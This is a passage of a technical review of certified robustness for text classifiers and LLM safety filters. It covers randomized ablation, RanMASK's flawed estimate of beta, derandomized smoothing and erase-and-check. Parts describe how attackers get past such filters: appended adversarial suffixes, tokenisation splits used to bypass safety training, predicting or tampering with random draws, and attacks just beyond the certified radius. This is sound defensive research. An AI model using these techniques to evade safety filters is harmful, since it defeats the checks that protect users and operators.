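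The comparison could hardly have turned out differently, as a short calculation that the paper does not make shows. Every subset of k positions overlaps the same fraction, Δ, of all possible sets of r positions. Averaging over all the sets therefore gives every subset equal weight, so the average of β is exactly p_A for any classifier and any r. In the headline, the five values of β are 1, 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 1, and their average is 0.9, the share of votes for sport. The small divergences reflect sampling noise and don't measure the largest β that an attacker could find.

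Zeng and colleagues also defend the estimate by arguing that β approaches p_A as the number of changed words grows, because a large set of positions overlaps nearly every subset. This is true of each individual set once Δ is close to 1, but no certificate is possible once Δ reaches 1/2, so the argument applies only to cases that can't be certified.

Putting p_A in place of β turns the condition into

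p_A × P0 > 1/2

This test uses only p_A and P0, so the tightness theorem applies to it. Whenever it certifies a change in a two-label vote that the plain bound would not, the certificate is false for some base classifier with the same vote shares.

### A review that depends on one word

Consider a film review of 100 words in which the defender keeps 30 in each copy, and suppose that the attacker may change one word. Here r = 1, so Δ is 0.30. The base classifier labels every copy that shows the word "love" positive. Of the copies that hide it, 70% are labelled positive and the rest negative, with no other word making any difference. The positive share is then

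p_A = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.79

The table gives the calculated result for different values of β.

| Basis for β | β | p_A − βΔ | Above 1/2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bound | 1 | 0.490 | no |
| RanMASK's estimate, β = p_A | 0.790 | 0.553 | yes |
| True value if the attacker changes "love" | 1 | 0.490 | no |
| True value if he changes any other word | 0.788 | 0.554 | yes |

RanMASK's test certifies the review against any single change. But if an attacker replaces "love" with a word that makes the base classifier return "negative" on every copy where that word is visible, only 49% of the copies are still positive. The smoothed classifier then returns "negative", so the certificate is false. The plain bound for the same review is 0.49, which is too low to certify it.

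Sampling doesn't prevent the error. Zeng and colleagues use 5,000 copies and subtract βΔ from a lower confidence limit on p_A instead of from p_A itself. That limit would be about 0.78 here, and subtracting βΔ would leave about 0.54, so the test would still pass. Their random-position algorithm wouldn't reveal the problem either. In 200 draws from 100 positions, the position of "love" would be drawn about twice, which would raise the average β only from 0.788 to 0.790.

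Votes that depend on a few words are common in sentiment analysis. Zeng and colleagues note that the sentiment of a text largely depends on a few specific words, and they give an example in which "love" is the only positive word among neutral ones. According to their descriptions, two of the attacks in their experiments, TextFooler and DeepWordBug, find the position where a change would do the most harm and then alter it, so such an attack will find "love" quickly.

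The size of the error depends on the vote share. With ten of 100 tokens kept, the plain bound requires a share above 0.773 to certify three changes, whereas RanMASK's test requires only 0.688. A text with a share of 0.69 would pass RanMASK's test, even though three changes could lower that share to about 0.42. This is close to the worst case, because a text that passes the test exactly as stated always keeps a share above √2 − 1, or about 0.41. At a share of 0.77, the certified radius is two changes under the plain bound and four under RanMASK's test.

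The RanMASK paper credits its tighter bound for certifying against changes to 11.62% of the words in an average AG News text, compared with Levine and Feizi's 1.02% of the pixels in an MNIST digit. Most of that difference arises because the text classifier needs to see fewer words than the digit classifier needs pixels. With 90% of a 43-word text hidden, each copy keeps four words, and the ceiling on the proportion of changed tokens is roughly 0.69/4, or 17%. With 45 pixels per copy, the ceiling is about 1.5%. The tighter bound's estimate of β lowers the required vote share only from 0.90 to 0.84 for five changes in the 43-word text.

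### What a sound version needs

A valid certificate needs an upper bound on β that holds for every set of r positions. The value 1 always qualifies and gives the plain bound. Any lower value requires evidence about every such set.

This is practical for a single change. For each position, the defender can count how many of the 5,000 copies he has already labelled both hide that position and vote for the leading label. The worst position is the one with the smallest count. To keep the total probability of error at α, he can allow each of the 100 estimates an error probability of α/100. Suppose the film review had the same vote share of 0.79, but the votes were spread evenly instead of depending on "love". The true surviving share would be about 0.55 for every word. With α at 5%, the lower confidence limit would be about 0.53, so the defender could certify one change where the plain bound certifies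 none.

More changes require a much larger search. A text of 100 tokens has 161,700 sets of three positions and about 75 million sets of five. The defender has to rule out every set, because a quick search that finds one damaging set may miss a worse one. If a few words determine the label, β will be close to 1 for those words and the extra work will gain almost nothing.

### Which later methods use the estimate

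At least two later methods adopted RanMASK's estimate. In *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied random masking to the language model Alpaca. They had the model fill in the masked words before classifying the text, or deleted the mask symbols when too little of the text was left. Their theorem contains βΔ, and they note that β is 1 in Levine and Feizi's work and approximately p_A in RanMASK. For certification, they refer to the lines of RanMASK's algorithm that include substituting p_A for β.

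*MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) also fills in the hidden words, but with a separate model trained for that purpose. It restates the theorem with β defined for the filled-in copies, which is valid as long as the filling model always produces the same output for the same masked text. It then sets β to p_A based only on RanMASK's results. Filling in the words can raise p_A, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who chooses the words that matter most, so the key-word example applies to both methods.

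For document ranking, *RobustMask* adopts RanMASK's intuition that a masked copy is unlikely to contain all the changed words, and that a few of them are usually not enough to fool the model. This may explain why masking defeats many real attacks, but a proof cannot rely on it because one visible changed word may be enough to change a vote.

RanMASK's certification algorithm, as printed, also has an error unrelated to β. It starts at zero changes, adds one each time the test passes, and returns the number at which the test first fails. A text that passes at zero and fails at one therefore gets a radius of 1 when it should get 0. The published results are consistent with this error. Zeng and colleagues report a median radius of 1 on SST2 with 20% of the words hidden. At that rate, any given word is visible in about 80% of the copies, so the copies unaffected by changing it can supply at most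 about 20% of the votes. Gietz and Kalita report the same median on AG News with only 10% of the words hidden. In both cases, a radius of 1 cannot satisfy the condition that p_A − βΔ exceeds 1/2, whether β is exact or estimated by p_A.

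## When is the guarantee probabilistic, and when is it deterministic?

The smoothed classifier's vote over random subsets of words has an exact result, so the guarantee is deterministic when the defender can check every subset. In the headline example, anyone who runs the base classifier on all ten word pairs gets the same count. For longer texts, the defender can only estimate the result from a sample of ablated copies. The guarantee is then probabilistic, because an unrepresentative sample can produce a false certificate.

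A certificate is deterministic if the defender has counted every vote that defines the classifier, and probabilistic if the defender has estimated the vote shares. The accepted error probability, α, applies only to the estimate, so an α of 0.001 means that, for any given text, the sampling has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a false certificate. It is not the rate at which attacks succeed, because a true certificate holds against every attack within its radius and a false one may fail against the same attack every time. Authors don't always use the terms this way. Cheng and colleagues, for example, call their certificate for chat prompts deterministic, although they estimate the vote shares from samples.

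### From a sample of votes to a radius

The usual procedure comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), which smoothed images with noise. Levine and Feizi used it unchanged for ablation. The defender labels a small sample of copies and picks the label with the most votes, then draws a fresh, larger sample, counts that label's votes and calculates a lower bound on its true share, p_A. The certified radius is the largest r for which this bound minus Δ is above one half. If the bound itself is no higher than one half, the procedure abstains.

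Testing the chosen label on a fresh sample prevents selection bias. Suppose two labels each had exactly half of the true vote. Either might get a clear majority in a sample by chance, so testing the winner on the same votes could produce a false certificate in both cases. With a label chosen beforehand, this could happen only if that particular label got the majority. If the first sample picks the wrong label, the second will usually show that its share is too low, and the procedure will abstain.

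Clopper and Pearson published the method for calculating the lower limit in 1934. Suppose 940 of 1,000 copies get the label "sport". A true share of 0.93 could easily produce that count, but a true share of 0.90 almost never would. The Clopper–Pearson limit is the share at which a count of 940 or more has a probability of exactly α, which is about 0.913 when α is 0.001. Whatever the true share is, the probability that the limit exceeds it is at most 0.001.

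Zeng and colleagues calculate the limit from the beta distribution, a standard distribution for unknown proportions. If n_A of n copies get the label, the limit is the value below which a fraction α of the distribution with parameters n_A and n − n_A + 1 lies. If the true share is p, the probability that all 1,000 sampled copies get the label is p^1000. Setting this equal to α = 0.001 gives a limit of 0.001^(1/1000), or about 0.993, for a unanimous vote. Even a unanimous sample can't prove that the share is 1, because a few copies outside the sample might get a different label.

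The table shows the results of the procedure for a 100-token text, with ten tokens kept in each copy and α set to 0.001. All the limits and radii are calculated values.

| Votes for the leading label | Lower limit on p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 0.933 | 5 |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 0.993 | 6 |
| 940 of 1,000 | 0.913 | 4 |
| 9,400 of 10,000 | 0.932 | 5 |
| 520 of 1,000 | 0.471 | abstains |

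A defender who knew that the true share was 0.94 could certify five changes. One who estimates the share from 1,000 copies can certify only four, and would need a larger sample to certify five. Certifying six changes, the maximum, requires at least 307 copies, all with the same label.

Estimation takes more copies under the margin condition, which also needs an upper limit on the runner-up's share. *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness* (2020) divides α between the two limits, so that the total probability of error stays within α. In the earlier example of a topic classifier with twelve labels, the leader has 45% of the votes and each of the others has 5%. If these shares were known exactly, the margin condition would certify two changes. A defender who has to estimate them might use half of α for the leader's limit and divide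 the rest among the eleven rivals. If his sample shows the same percentages, 10,000 copies certify only one change, and he needs about 20,000 to certify two.

Each copy requires a run of the base classifier. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) identifies the time needed to certify and classify as the main weakness of randomized smoothing. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) notes that certification takes a lot of computation because the second sample is typically large.

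### How errors add up over many texts

Since α applies to each certificate separately, a service that issues many certificates is likely to issue some false ones. With α at 0.001, the chance of at least one error among a thousand independent certificates could be as high as 63%, and a million certificates could include up to 1,000 false ones on average. At the 95% confidence level that Levine and Feizi used for handwritten digits, up to 500 certificates per 10,000 images could be false on average.

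The actual number is probably much lower, because overestimating p_A does harm only if it pushes the limit past a threshold where the radius increases, and most estimates are not that close to a threshold.

Reducing α also weakens the certificate only slightly. If 1,000 copies agree and α is one in a billion, the lower limit is still 0.979, which is just enough to certify six changes in the 100-token text. The probability that any of a million such certificates is wrong would be at most one in a thousand. A defender can therefore get a guarantee that covers a whole day's messages by choosing a small enough α, but the 0.001 used in a typical experiment is too large.

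### The vote in the deployed system is also an estimate

The certificate describes the exact vote of the smoothed classifier. A deployed system estimates that vote by sampling ablated copies of each text it receives and returning the label that wins in the sample. Levine and Feizi point out that their certificate doesn't necessarily apply to such an estimate, so they use a separate sampling procedure for classification. This procedure has its own failure rate and may abstain when the leading labels are too close to tell apart.

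This matters most near the edge of the radius. In the 100-token text, six changes can reduce the right label's share of the vote from 1 to 0.522, which is still a majority. But if the system draws 1,000 copies of the altered text and there are two labels, the chance that the right label fails to win a majority of those copies works out to about 8%. An attacker who submits the text ten times, with fresh copies drawn each time, has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. With 10,000 copies, the failure rate for one submission drops below one in 100,000.

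Abstaining prevents most wrong answers, but an attacker can exploit it. A system that returned a label only when it could identify the leading label from 1,000 copies with 99.9% confidence would abstain on this altered text more than 95% of the time. If the operator lets messages through when the filter abstains, the attacker succeeds without changing the label.

### When the attack came before the certificate

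Published experiments calculate certificates for unaltered test texts. Each certificate shows how many changes an attacker could make to a text without changing its label. A deployed filter receives text that someone may already have altered, and it doesn't have the original for comparison.

The certificate is still useful because distance is symmetric. If the attacker changed at most r tokens and the received text has a certified radius of at least r, the original lies within that radius, so the smoothed classifier would give it the same label. If the received text has a radius of 5 and the attacker changed 2 tokens, the original has a radius of at least 3.

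All of this depends on the attacker staying within the budget, which can't be verified from the certificate. An attacker who replaces all five words of the football headline with words about tax can produce a unanimous vote for "business". The new headline then has a certified radius of 1, the same as the original had for "sport", so a large radius on a received text isn't evidence that the text is genuine.

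### Counting every subset

For short texts, the defender can classify every possible ablated copy instead of estimating the vote from a sample. A text of 20 tokens with two kept in each copy has C(20, 2) = 190 subsets, far fewer than the usual number of samples. Changing five tokens can affect at most 85 of them. A label with 181 votes therefore keeps at least 96, a majority, and its certificate for five changes has no probability of error, provided that the base classifier always gives the same copy the same label. A sample of 1,000 copies with the same proportion of votes would certify only four changes and require more than five times as many classifier calls.

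Labelling every subset soon becomes impractical. Keeping ten of 100 tokens gives about 1.7 × 10^13 subsets, and a machine that labelled 1,000 copies a second would need about 550 years. The best setting for handwritten digits, which keeps 45 of 784 pixels, has about 4 × 10^73 subsets.

Zeng and colleagues overstate the difficulty of exact counting for short texts. To show that it is infeasible, they take a text of 20 words with at most five masked and arrive at 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480 results. This counts each set of five words 120 times, once for every order in which they could be picked. There are 15,504 different sets of five, or 21,700 sets including those with fewer than five masked words. RanMASK usually samples 5,000 copies, so an exact count for this example would take about three to four times as long as sampling.

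### Voting over a fixed list of subsets

A defender can also get a deterministic result for a long text by voting over a short, fixed list of subsets. The defender may choose the list at random, but then keeps it unchanged and even publishes it. The vote over this list defines a new smoothed classifier, and the defender can count all its votes.

With a short list of subsets, the hypergeometric formula no longer gives the share an attacker can affect, because it averages over all possible subsets and the tokens in a short list don't all appear equally often. In a list of 1,000 random subsets of ten tokens from 100, each token appears 100 times on average. By a rough calculation, the most frequent one appears about 125 times, and an attacker who knows the list will change that one. The defender has to find the largest number of listed subsets that an attacker can affect by changing r tokens.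 The leading label is safe if its lead over the runner-up is more than twice that number.

This maximum can be hard to find when subsets overlap. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, note that calculating the best radius for overlapping sets is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. Adding up the counts of the r most frequent positions gives a safe upper limit, but it double-counts any subset that contains two of these positions.

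With disjoint groups the problem disappears. If each token belongs to exactly one group, r changed tokens can reach at most r groups. Writing n_A and n_B for the two leading labels' vote counts, the condition is

n_A − n_B > 2r

With ten groups of ten tokens, the leading label can be ahead by at most ten votes, so the method can certify at most four changes, because a fifth could produce a tie. Some methods always break ties in favour of the label that comes first in a fixed order, so they can certify a fifth change if that label is the leader.

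Random subsets of ten tokens certify the same text against up to six changes, even though each token appears in 10% of the copies under both methods. Five changes affect 50% of the disjoint groups if the attacker puts each change in a different group. They affect only 41.6% of the random subsets, because some of those subsets contain more than one changed token.

The comparison reverses when the changes are next to each other. Suppose the attacker replaces 20 adjacent tokens and the groups are contiguous, with tokens 1 to 10 in the first, 11 to 20 in the second, and so on. The altered run touches at most three groups, so a lead of more than six votes, such as nine to one, is enough. Random subsets can't certify 20 changes at this retention rate, because about 90% of them contain at least one changed token. The group result depends on the groups being contiguous, because the same run would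 reach all ten if each group took every tenth token.

### Derandomized smoothing

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, exploited the same advantage in images. Their attacker can change every pixel inside a small square, like someone putting a sticker on a road sign. In the most effective version of their defence, each copy shows a vertical band of pixel columns and hides the rest. One band starts at each column, wrapping around the edge if necessary, so a CIFAR-10 photograph, which is 32 pixels wide, has 32 bands of any given width. Classifying them all takes 32 runs of the model, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for random ablation.

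A patch m pixels wide touches m + s − 1 bands of width s. A patch five pixels wide therefore touches eight of the 32 bands of width four, so a lead of more than 16 votes guarantees the label. For patches of 5 × 5 pixels, Levine and Feizi reported a certified accuracy of 57.6% on CIFAR-10, with 83.8% of unaltered images classified correctly. In the paper's first version, certified accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 8.0% with random subsets to 52.8% with the new certificate. The random-subset certificate had to cover any 25 pixels, while the new one covered only 25 pixels in a square.

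Exact counting also lets the base classifier abstain on copies that show nothing useful, because the defender no longer has to assume that every unproved vote might go to the runner-up. Abstaining increased certified accuracy considerably on the digits but had little effect on CIFAR-10.

The same design would work on a text, with a window of adjacent tokens instead of a band of columns. The table compares this design with the other options for a text of 100 tokens, with ten visible in each copy. The figures are calculated for a unanimous vote without a tie-breaking rule.

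| Copies in the vote | Model runs | Most scattered changes certified | Can certify a replaced run of 20? | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subsets, sampled | usually thousands | 6 | no | probabilistic |
| All subsets | 1.7 × 10^13 | 6 | no | deterministic |
| Ten contiguous groups | 10 | 4 | yes | deterministic |
| 100 overlapping windows | 100 | 4 | yes | deterministic |

These limits don't account for the base classifier's accuracy, which may be higher with contiguous tokens because they preserve phrases. The limits also apply only to replaced tokens, not inserted ones.

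### Feature partition aggregation

Hammoudeh and Lowd's method, feature partition aggregation, goes further and trains a separate model on each disjoint group of features. A feature is a single input value, such as a pixel or a column in a table. An attacker who changes one feature can alter only one model's vote, even if they also change that feature throughout the training data. The certified radius is half the gap between the two leading labels' vote counts, rounded down after accounting for ties.

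Disjoint groups can certify larger radii than random ablation. Feature partition aggregation, with one model per group, had a median certified radius of 13 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 12 on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Random ablation with the improved estimates of Jia and colleagues reached 10 on both. At its larger radius on MNIST, feature partition aggregation classified fewer digits correctly, 87.2% compared with 93.1% for random ablation. With settings that gave the same median radius of 10, feature partition aggregation classified 96.1% correctly.

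Each of the 60 models for the digits received only about 13 pixels, whereas the ablation classifier received 25. They probably succeeded because each model always received the same positions and could specialise in them, while an ablation classifier has to handle any random selection. Spreading each group of positions evenly across the image, rather than choosing groups at random, raised certified accuracy on the digits by up to 11.9 percentage points.

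Part of the advantage came from a different voting rule. The median radius on the digits was 12 with a run-off, in which models that had voted for other labels help decide between the top two. With an ordinary vote it was only 9, compared with 10 for random ablation. A filter that sorts prompts into safe and unsafe would gain nothing from a run-off, because it has only two labels.

Certifying one digit took 2.9 milliseconds instead of 0.68 seconds, and one CIFAR-10 image took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 5.4 seconds. But training on one machine was about ten times slower, because there were 60 models to train for the digits and 115 for CIFAR-10.

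### Deterministic certificates made for text

Feature partition aggregation doesn't transfer directly to text, because a word's position in a message has no fixed role, unlike a column's position in a table. Pei, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *TextGuard*, solved this by grouping the words themselves instead of their positions. A hash function turns each word into a number that assigns it to one of three, five or seven groups, and the same word always goes to the same group in every training and test text. The defender trains one classifier per group and takes a majority vote.

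Pei and colleagues designed the method against backdoor attacks, in which someone adds trigger words to some of the training texts so that the finished model gives a chosen label whenever those words appear. A trigger of r different words can affect at most r groups, no matter how often or where the attacker inserts them. The defender also sorts the words in each group into a fixed order, so rearranging a sentence has no effect. With seven groups, the method can certify predictions against triggers of up to three words.

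This guarantee counts distinct added words rather than changed positions, so its size isn't comparable with an ℓ0 radius. Replacing a word removes one and adds another, which can affect two groups, so by the same counting seven groups would tolerate only one replaced word. The method also destroys much of the sentence. Pei and colleagues offer a more accurate variant that shows each classifier the full test text but has no guarantee.

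*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies voting over disjoint parts to text generation by treating each token choice as a classification. It divides the training data rather than the prompt, so it protects against poisoned training examples but not altered prompts.

For harmful prompts, *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the majority vote with a procedure called erase-and-check. The procedure deletes tokens from a prompt in every permitted way, runs a safety filter on the prompt and each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. Suppose an attacker appends 20 tokens of gibberish to a harmful request. One of the shortened versions is then exactly the original request, so the procedure rejects the attack if the filter recognises the original as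 harmful.

The proof for erase-and-check needs only one flagged version of the prompt, whereas a majority vote needs more than half. Kumar and colleagues show that if the defender deletes up to 20 tokens from the end, a majority vote over the shortened prompts can certify at most ten appended tokens, while erase-and-check covers all 20. It can do this because it certifies only the verdict "harmful", much as Delattre and colleagues certify only "unsafe".

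Certified detection equals the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts. It was 100% on 120 test prompts for a filter built on DistilBERT, a small language model, and 92% for one built on Llama 2. A filter that flagged everything would also achieve 100%, so these figures mean little without the results on safe prompts. When the procedure deleted up to 20 tokens from the end, the DistilBERT version correctly passed 98% of safe prompts in tests and the Llama 2 version 97%, but these rates are not guaranteed.

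Checking every shortened version of a prompt removes one source of chance, but the filter can introduce another. Llama 2's answers vary from run to run, so the 92% is an estimate. Kumar and colleagues averaged 60,000 answers to get within one percentage point of the true value at 99.9% confidence. The DistilBERT filter always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so its certificate is deterministic.

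Erase-and-check covers added tokens but not replaced ones, because deleting a replacement does not restore the original word. It also becomes slow when the additions can be anywhere in the prompt. Covering up to 20 tokens added at the end requires 21 checks, but covering up to six scattered through a 100-token prompt requires more than a billion. Even for safe prompts averaging about 14 tokens, the DistilBERT version took 28 seconds per prompt to cover six scattered additions, and 0.3 seconds to cover two.

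Random sampling can't reduce this computation without losing the certificate. Sampling works for token ablation because the guarantee depends on vote shares, which a large random sample can estimate. The erase-and-check guarantee depends on checking one particular version of the prompt, and a random 30% of the versions will leave it out 70% of the time. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, checking 30% of the versions still detected more than 90% of harmful prompts with appended attacks, but they offer this variant only as a practical defence, without a guarantee.

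## Which attacks does the certificate cover?

The randomized ablation certificate covers attacks that replace up to r tokens. It does not cover attacks that add or remove tokens, because the proof compares the original and attacked texts position by position. Erase-and-check, by contrast, covers added tokens but not replaced ones.

Within that limit, the proof covers a very strong attacker. The attacker may know the base classifier's parameters, the retention rate and the certification procedure, and Huang and colleagues also allow unlimited computing power. The attacker may pick the r positions where changes do the most harm and put a synonym, an antonym, a misspelling or gibberish in each. Zeng and colleagues define an adversarial example as a text that stays close to the original in meaning, but their proof doesn't use that condition, so it also covers replacements that make no sense.

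Zeng and colleagues describe SAFER, a certified defence that Ye, Gong and Liu published in 2020, as protecting against any combination of synonym substitutions, but only if the defender knows the attacker's synonym table. An attacker could replace every word in a review and still be within SAFER's guarantee, as long as each replacement is in the table. Changing "striker" to "broker", or to "str1ker", would fall outside the guarantee. Ablation covers both of those changes, but only if the attacker changes no more than a few words.

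### What the attacker may not do

The certificate holds only if the attacker changes at most r tokens, and nothing in the method enforces that limit. An attacker can calculate the certified radius and look for attacks just beyond it. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) reports that Cullen and colleagues did this against image classifiers smoothed with Gaussian noise and found adversarial examples more often than the best earlier attacks. An attack just outside the radius is still far from certain to succeed. In tests by Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet photographs, the probability of finding an adversarial example was 17% at one and a half times the certified radius and 53% at twice the radius.

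The certificate holds only if the attacker also leaves unchanged the tokens that the defender keeps visible in every copy. In the chat prompts of Cheng and colleagues, these are the operator's instructions and the formatting around the user's message. A user who imitates this formatting is still only changing tokens in his own message, so they count like any other changed tokens. But if an application pastes a web page into the fixed part of the prompt, the page's author can change tokens that no copy hides.

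Finally, the attacker must not be able to predict which subsets the deployed system will draw.

### Predictable and reused draws

The theorem describes the vote over all subsets. An attacker can't change that vote by knowing how the defender samples from them, so Huang and colleagues can safely let their attacker know the source of randomness. This reasoning doesn't apply to the label that a deployed system returns, because that label depends on the particular copies in the sample.

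Suppose a system labels 100-token messages by a vote over 20 randomly ablated copies, each with ten tokens visible, and that for one message the vote over all possible subsets would be unanimous. Changing three tokens affects 27% of all subsets, well below the certificate's limit. An attacker who can't predict the 20 copies will affect ten or more of them less than 3% of the time. An attacker who can predict them can choose tokens that appear unusually often. By a rough calculation, he can find three tokens such that about 13 of the 20 copies contain at least one of them, and changing those three can reverse the system's answer. The theorem still holds, since the right label keeps at least 73% of the votes over all subsets, but the system counts only the votes from its 20 copies.

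A larger sample reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the attacker can predict 1,000 copies, three changes are no longer enough, because even the most frequent token appears in only about 125 copies. Six changes are probably enough. They affect 47.8% of all subsets, so a unanimous label would keep its majority over all subsets, but six well-chosen positions can affect roughly 560 of the 1,000 copies.

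This is an argument for fresh, secret draws each time. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue for reusing draws instead, because fresh ones give an attacker a new chance with each resubmission of the same input. They tested this by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouping the results into votes of different sizes. When each vote used new noise, accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew. When every vote used the same noise, accuracy stayed constant and was higher against a persistent attacker at every vote size they tried.

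Lucas and colleagues also checked whether fixed noise makes a single, carefully optimised attack easier. With about five or more noisy copies, a standard gradient attack did equally well against fixed and freshly sampled noise. This is reassuring for images under Gaussian noise, where every copy contains every pixel, but it is weaker evidence for ablation, where a fixed list of subsets shows some tokens more often than others and an attacker can look up which.

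A defender can compute the random seed from the message and a secret key, so that the same message always produces the same copies and an outsider can't predict them. An attacker with changes to spare can still try again by altering an unimportant word to get a new draw. Alternatively, the defender can publish a fixed list and count its votes exactly, as the deterministic methods do.

### Attacks on the random number generator

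Things are worse if the attacker can tamper with the random numbers. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson showed this for smoothing with Gaussian noise. They modified PCG64, the default random number generator in NumPy, a widely used Python numerical library. PCG64 produces 64-bit numbers. For each number, the software that converts them to Gaussian noise uses eight bits to choose a range, one bit for the sign and the other 55 to place the value within the range. Changing only the sign bit is enough to skew the noise.

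The strongest attack made all the noise positive. The experiment certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with 10,000 noisy copies each and compared the radii with those from the untouched generator, excluding images on which the two versions disagreed about the label. The certified radius was more than 1.5 times too large for 28% of the images, and 81 times too large in the worst case. With a milder attack that flipped only some of the signs, the radius was more than 1.5 times too large for 9% of the images.

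With a million bits per test, three of the 15 randomness tests recommended by NIST caught every version of the attack, although the paper's abstract states that the tests fail to detect it. But NIST's minimum for those three tests is 100 bits, and the mildest versions began to fail them clearly only above 100,000 bits. A separate test for whether the noise was Gaussian missed one version even with 5,000 samples. Dahiya and colleagues rule out continuous checking because the NIST tests take hours to run. They want official tests for the distributions that machine learning uses, and want designers of critical systems to treat the code that shapes the noise as part of what has to be trusted.

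The ablation formula assumes that every subset of tokens is equally likely to be kept, so tampering with the random number generator could invalidate it even though ablation uses no Gaussian noise. Suppose a tampered generator kept each of three particular tokens in 30% of the copies instead of 10%. Changing those three could then affect about 66% of the votes, assuming independent draws, whereas the formula allows for 27%. Any certificate based on the formula could be false, and the attacker who planted the bias would know which tokens to change.

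A wrong answer within the certified radius doesn't prove that the certificate is false, because a sampled majority vote can go wrong by chance. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) makes this objection to Jin and colleagues, who had reported breaking certificates by exploiting the way computers round numbers, but appeared to count any wrong sampled vote as a successful attack. To refute a certificate, an attacker has to show with high confidence that the wrong label leads in the exact vote on the altered input, which requires a clear gap between the labels in a large enough sample.

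### One inserted token moves all the others

The certificate no longer applies if an attacker adds one word to the football headline to make it "Striker now scores late penalty kick", even though all five original words are still there in the same order. The two texts have different lengths, so the ℓ0 distance between them is undefined. Cutting the new headline to five words gives "Striker now scores late penalty", which differs from the original in four of the five positions. An insertion at the start of a 100-token text can change all 100 positions.

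When the attacker inserts a word, the proof fails at the step where it pairs identical copies. A copy of the original headline that shows only "scores" and "penalty" reads "· scores · penalty ·". A copy of the new headline that shows the same two words and hides the inserted one reads "· · scores · penalty ·". These are different inputs, so the base classifier may label them differently. The same problem arises if the defender hides tokens by switching off the model's attention to them, because the visible tokens keep their new positions.

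Huang and colleagues point out that the same problem can arise with texts of equal length. Removing the first word and adding one at the end gives "Scores late penalty kick today". These two edits change all five positions.

Cheng and colleagues are inconsistent about which attacks the certificate covers. They describe an attacker whose insertions, deletions and substitutions all count towards the ℓ0 budget, but the distance in their theorem is the number of positions at which two prompts of the same length hold different tokens. The certificate therefore covers only substitutions, and a radius of 5 gives no protection against an attacker who inserts a single word at the start of a prompt.

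### Tokens, words and characters

An attacker who only misspells a word can cause the same shift without meaning to. Language models split text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a rare or misspelled word usually breaks into more tokens than a common one. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, illustrate this with a small vocabulary that contains the single letters and the pieces "re", "ol", "ution" and "revolution". The word "revolution" can then be a single token, but swapping two letters to get "revolutoin" produces eight: "re", "v", "ol", "u", "t", "o", "i" and "n". The seven extra tokens move everything after the word by seven positions.

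An attacker who can send tokens directly, instead of text, doesn't need the typing error, because he can choose an unusual split of the same words. Steger and colleagues found that random alternative splits reduced the accuracy of a small Llama model by 29.8%. The effect depends on the task. With a larger Llama model, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 72.3% on puzzles about the letters in words, but only from 81.4% to 80.2% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Geh and colleagues (2025) used such splits to get past a model's safety training without changing any characters in the request. A defender can prevent this by accepting only text and splitting it himself. He can also train the model on random splits. Steger and colleagues found that this made the model much less sensitive to them, but it comes without a proof.

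RanMASK avoids most of the problem by counting words. It replaces each hidden word with a single mask symbol, however many tokens the word had. A copy that hides "revolutoin" is therefore identical to one that hides "revolution", and the misspelling counts as one change. With one symbol per token, the two copies would contain different numbers of masks and would no longer match.

The choice of unit also affects the vote share a certificate needs. Take a text of 50 words with two tokens each, and an attacker who replaces three words with others of the same length. If each copy shows five whole words, the attack leaves 72.4% of the subsets untouched, so the certificate needs a vote share above 0.776. If each copy instead shows ten single tokens, the same amount of text, the attacker has changed six tokens out of 100, which leaves 52.2% of the subsets untouched and raises the required share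 to 0.978. Fewer copies contain the attacker's text when both tokens of a word are shown or hidden together.

A certified radius of three words is a stronger claim than a radius of three tokens, and there is no exact conversion between the two. A radius of five tokens might not cover one misspelled word. A radius of one word covers any replacement for that word, even a long run of characters, provided that the system still treats it as a single word. But counting words doesn't help against a space inserted in the middle of "penalty", which splits one word into two and shifts all the later ones. The claim that RanMASK protects against character-level changes therefore holds only for changes that keep the number of words the same.

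### Text added at the end

Many attacks on chatbots append a string to the request. This is the one kind of insertion that a defender can treat as a replacement, by padding each message to a fixed length of, say, 100 tokens. If an attacker appends 20 tokens to an 80-token message, the new tokens replace 20 padding symbols and nothing else moves, so the ℓ0 distance is 20. For the proof to apply, the defender has to draw the subsets from all 100 positions, including the padding, and a hidden padding symbol has to look the same as a hidden word.

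The cost is that the certificate must now survive 20 changes out of 100. The table gives the calculated values.

| Positions kept (k) | P0 | p_A must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.638 | 0.862 |
| 3 | 0.508 | 0.992 |
| 4 | 0.403 | impossible |

Each copy can show at most three positions, of which on average only 2.4 hold a token from the message and the rest hold padding. With three positions kept, 0.7% of the copies of the original message show only padding, and the certificate allows at most 0.8% of all copies to receive another label. Keeping one position lowers the requirement to 70% of the votes, but a fifth of the copies then show only a padding symbol. If those votes go to another label, the base classifier must label seven out of eight of the remaining copies correctly, each from a single token of the message.

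Shorter additions are easier to certify against. A certificate against ten appended tokens allows six positions per copy, and one against five allows 12. Erase-and-check is probably better for a defender who worries only about text added at the end and needs to certify only the verdict "harmful".

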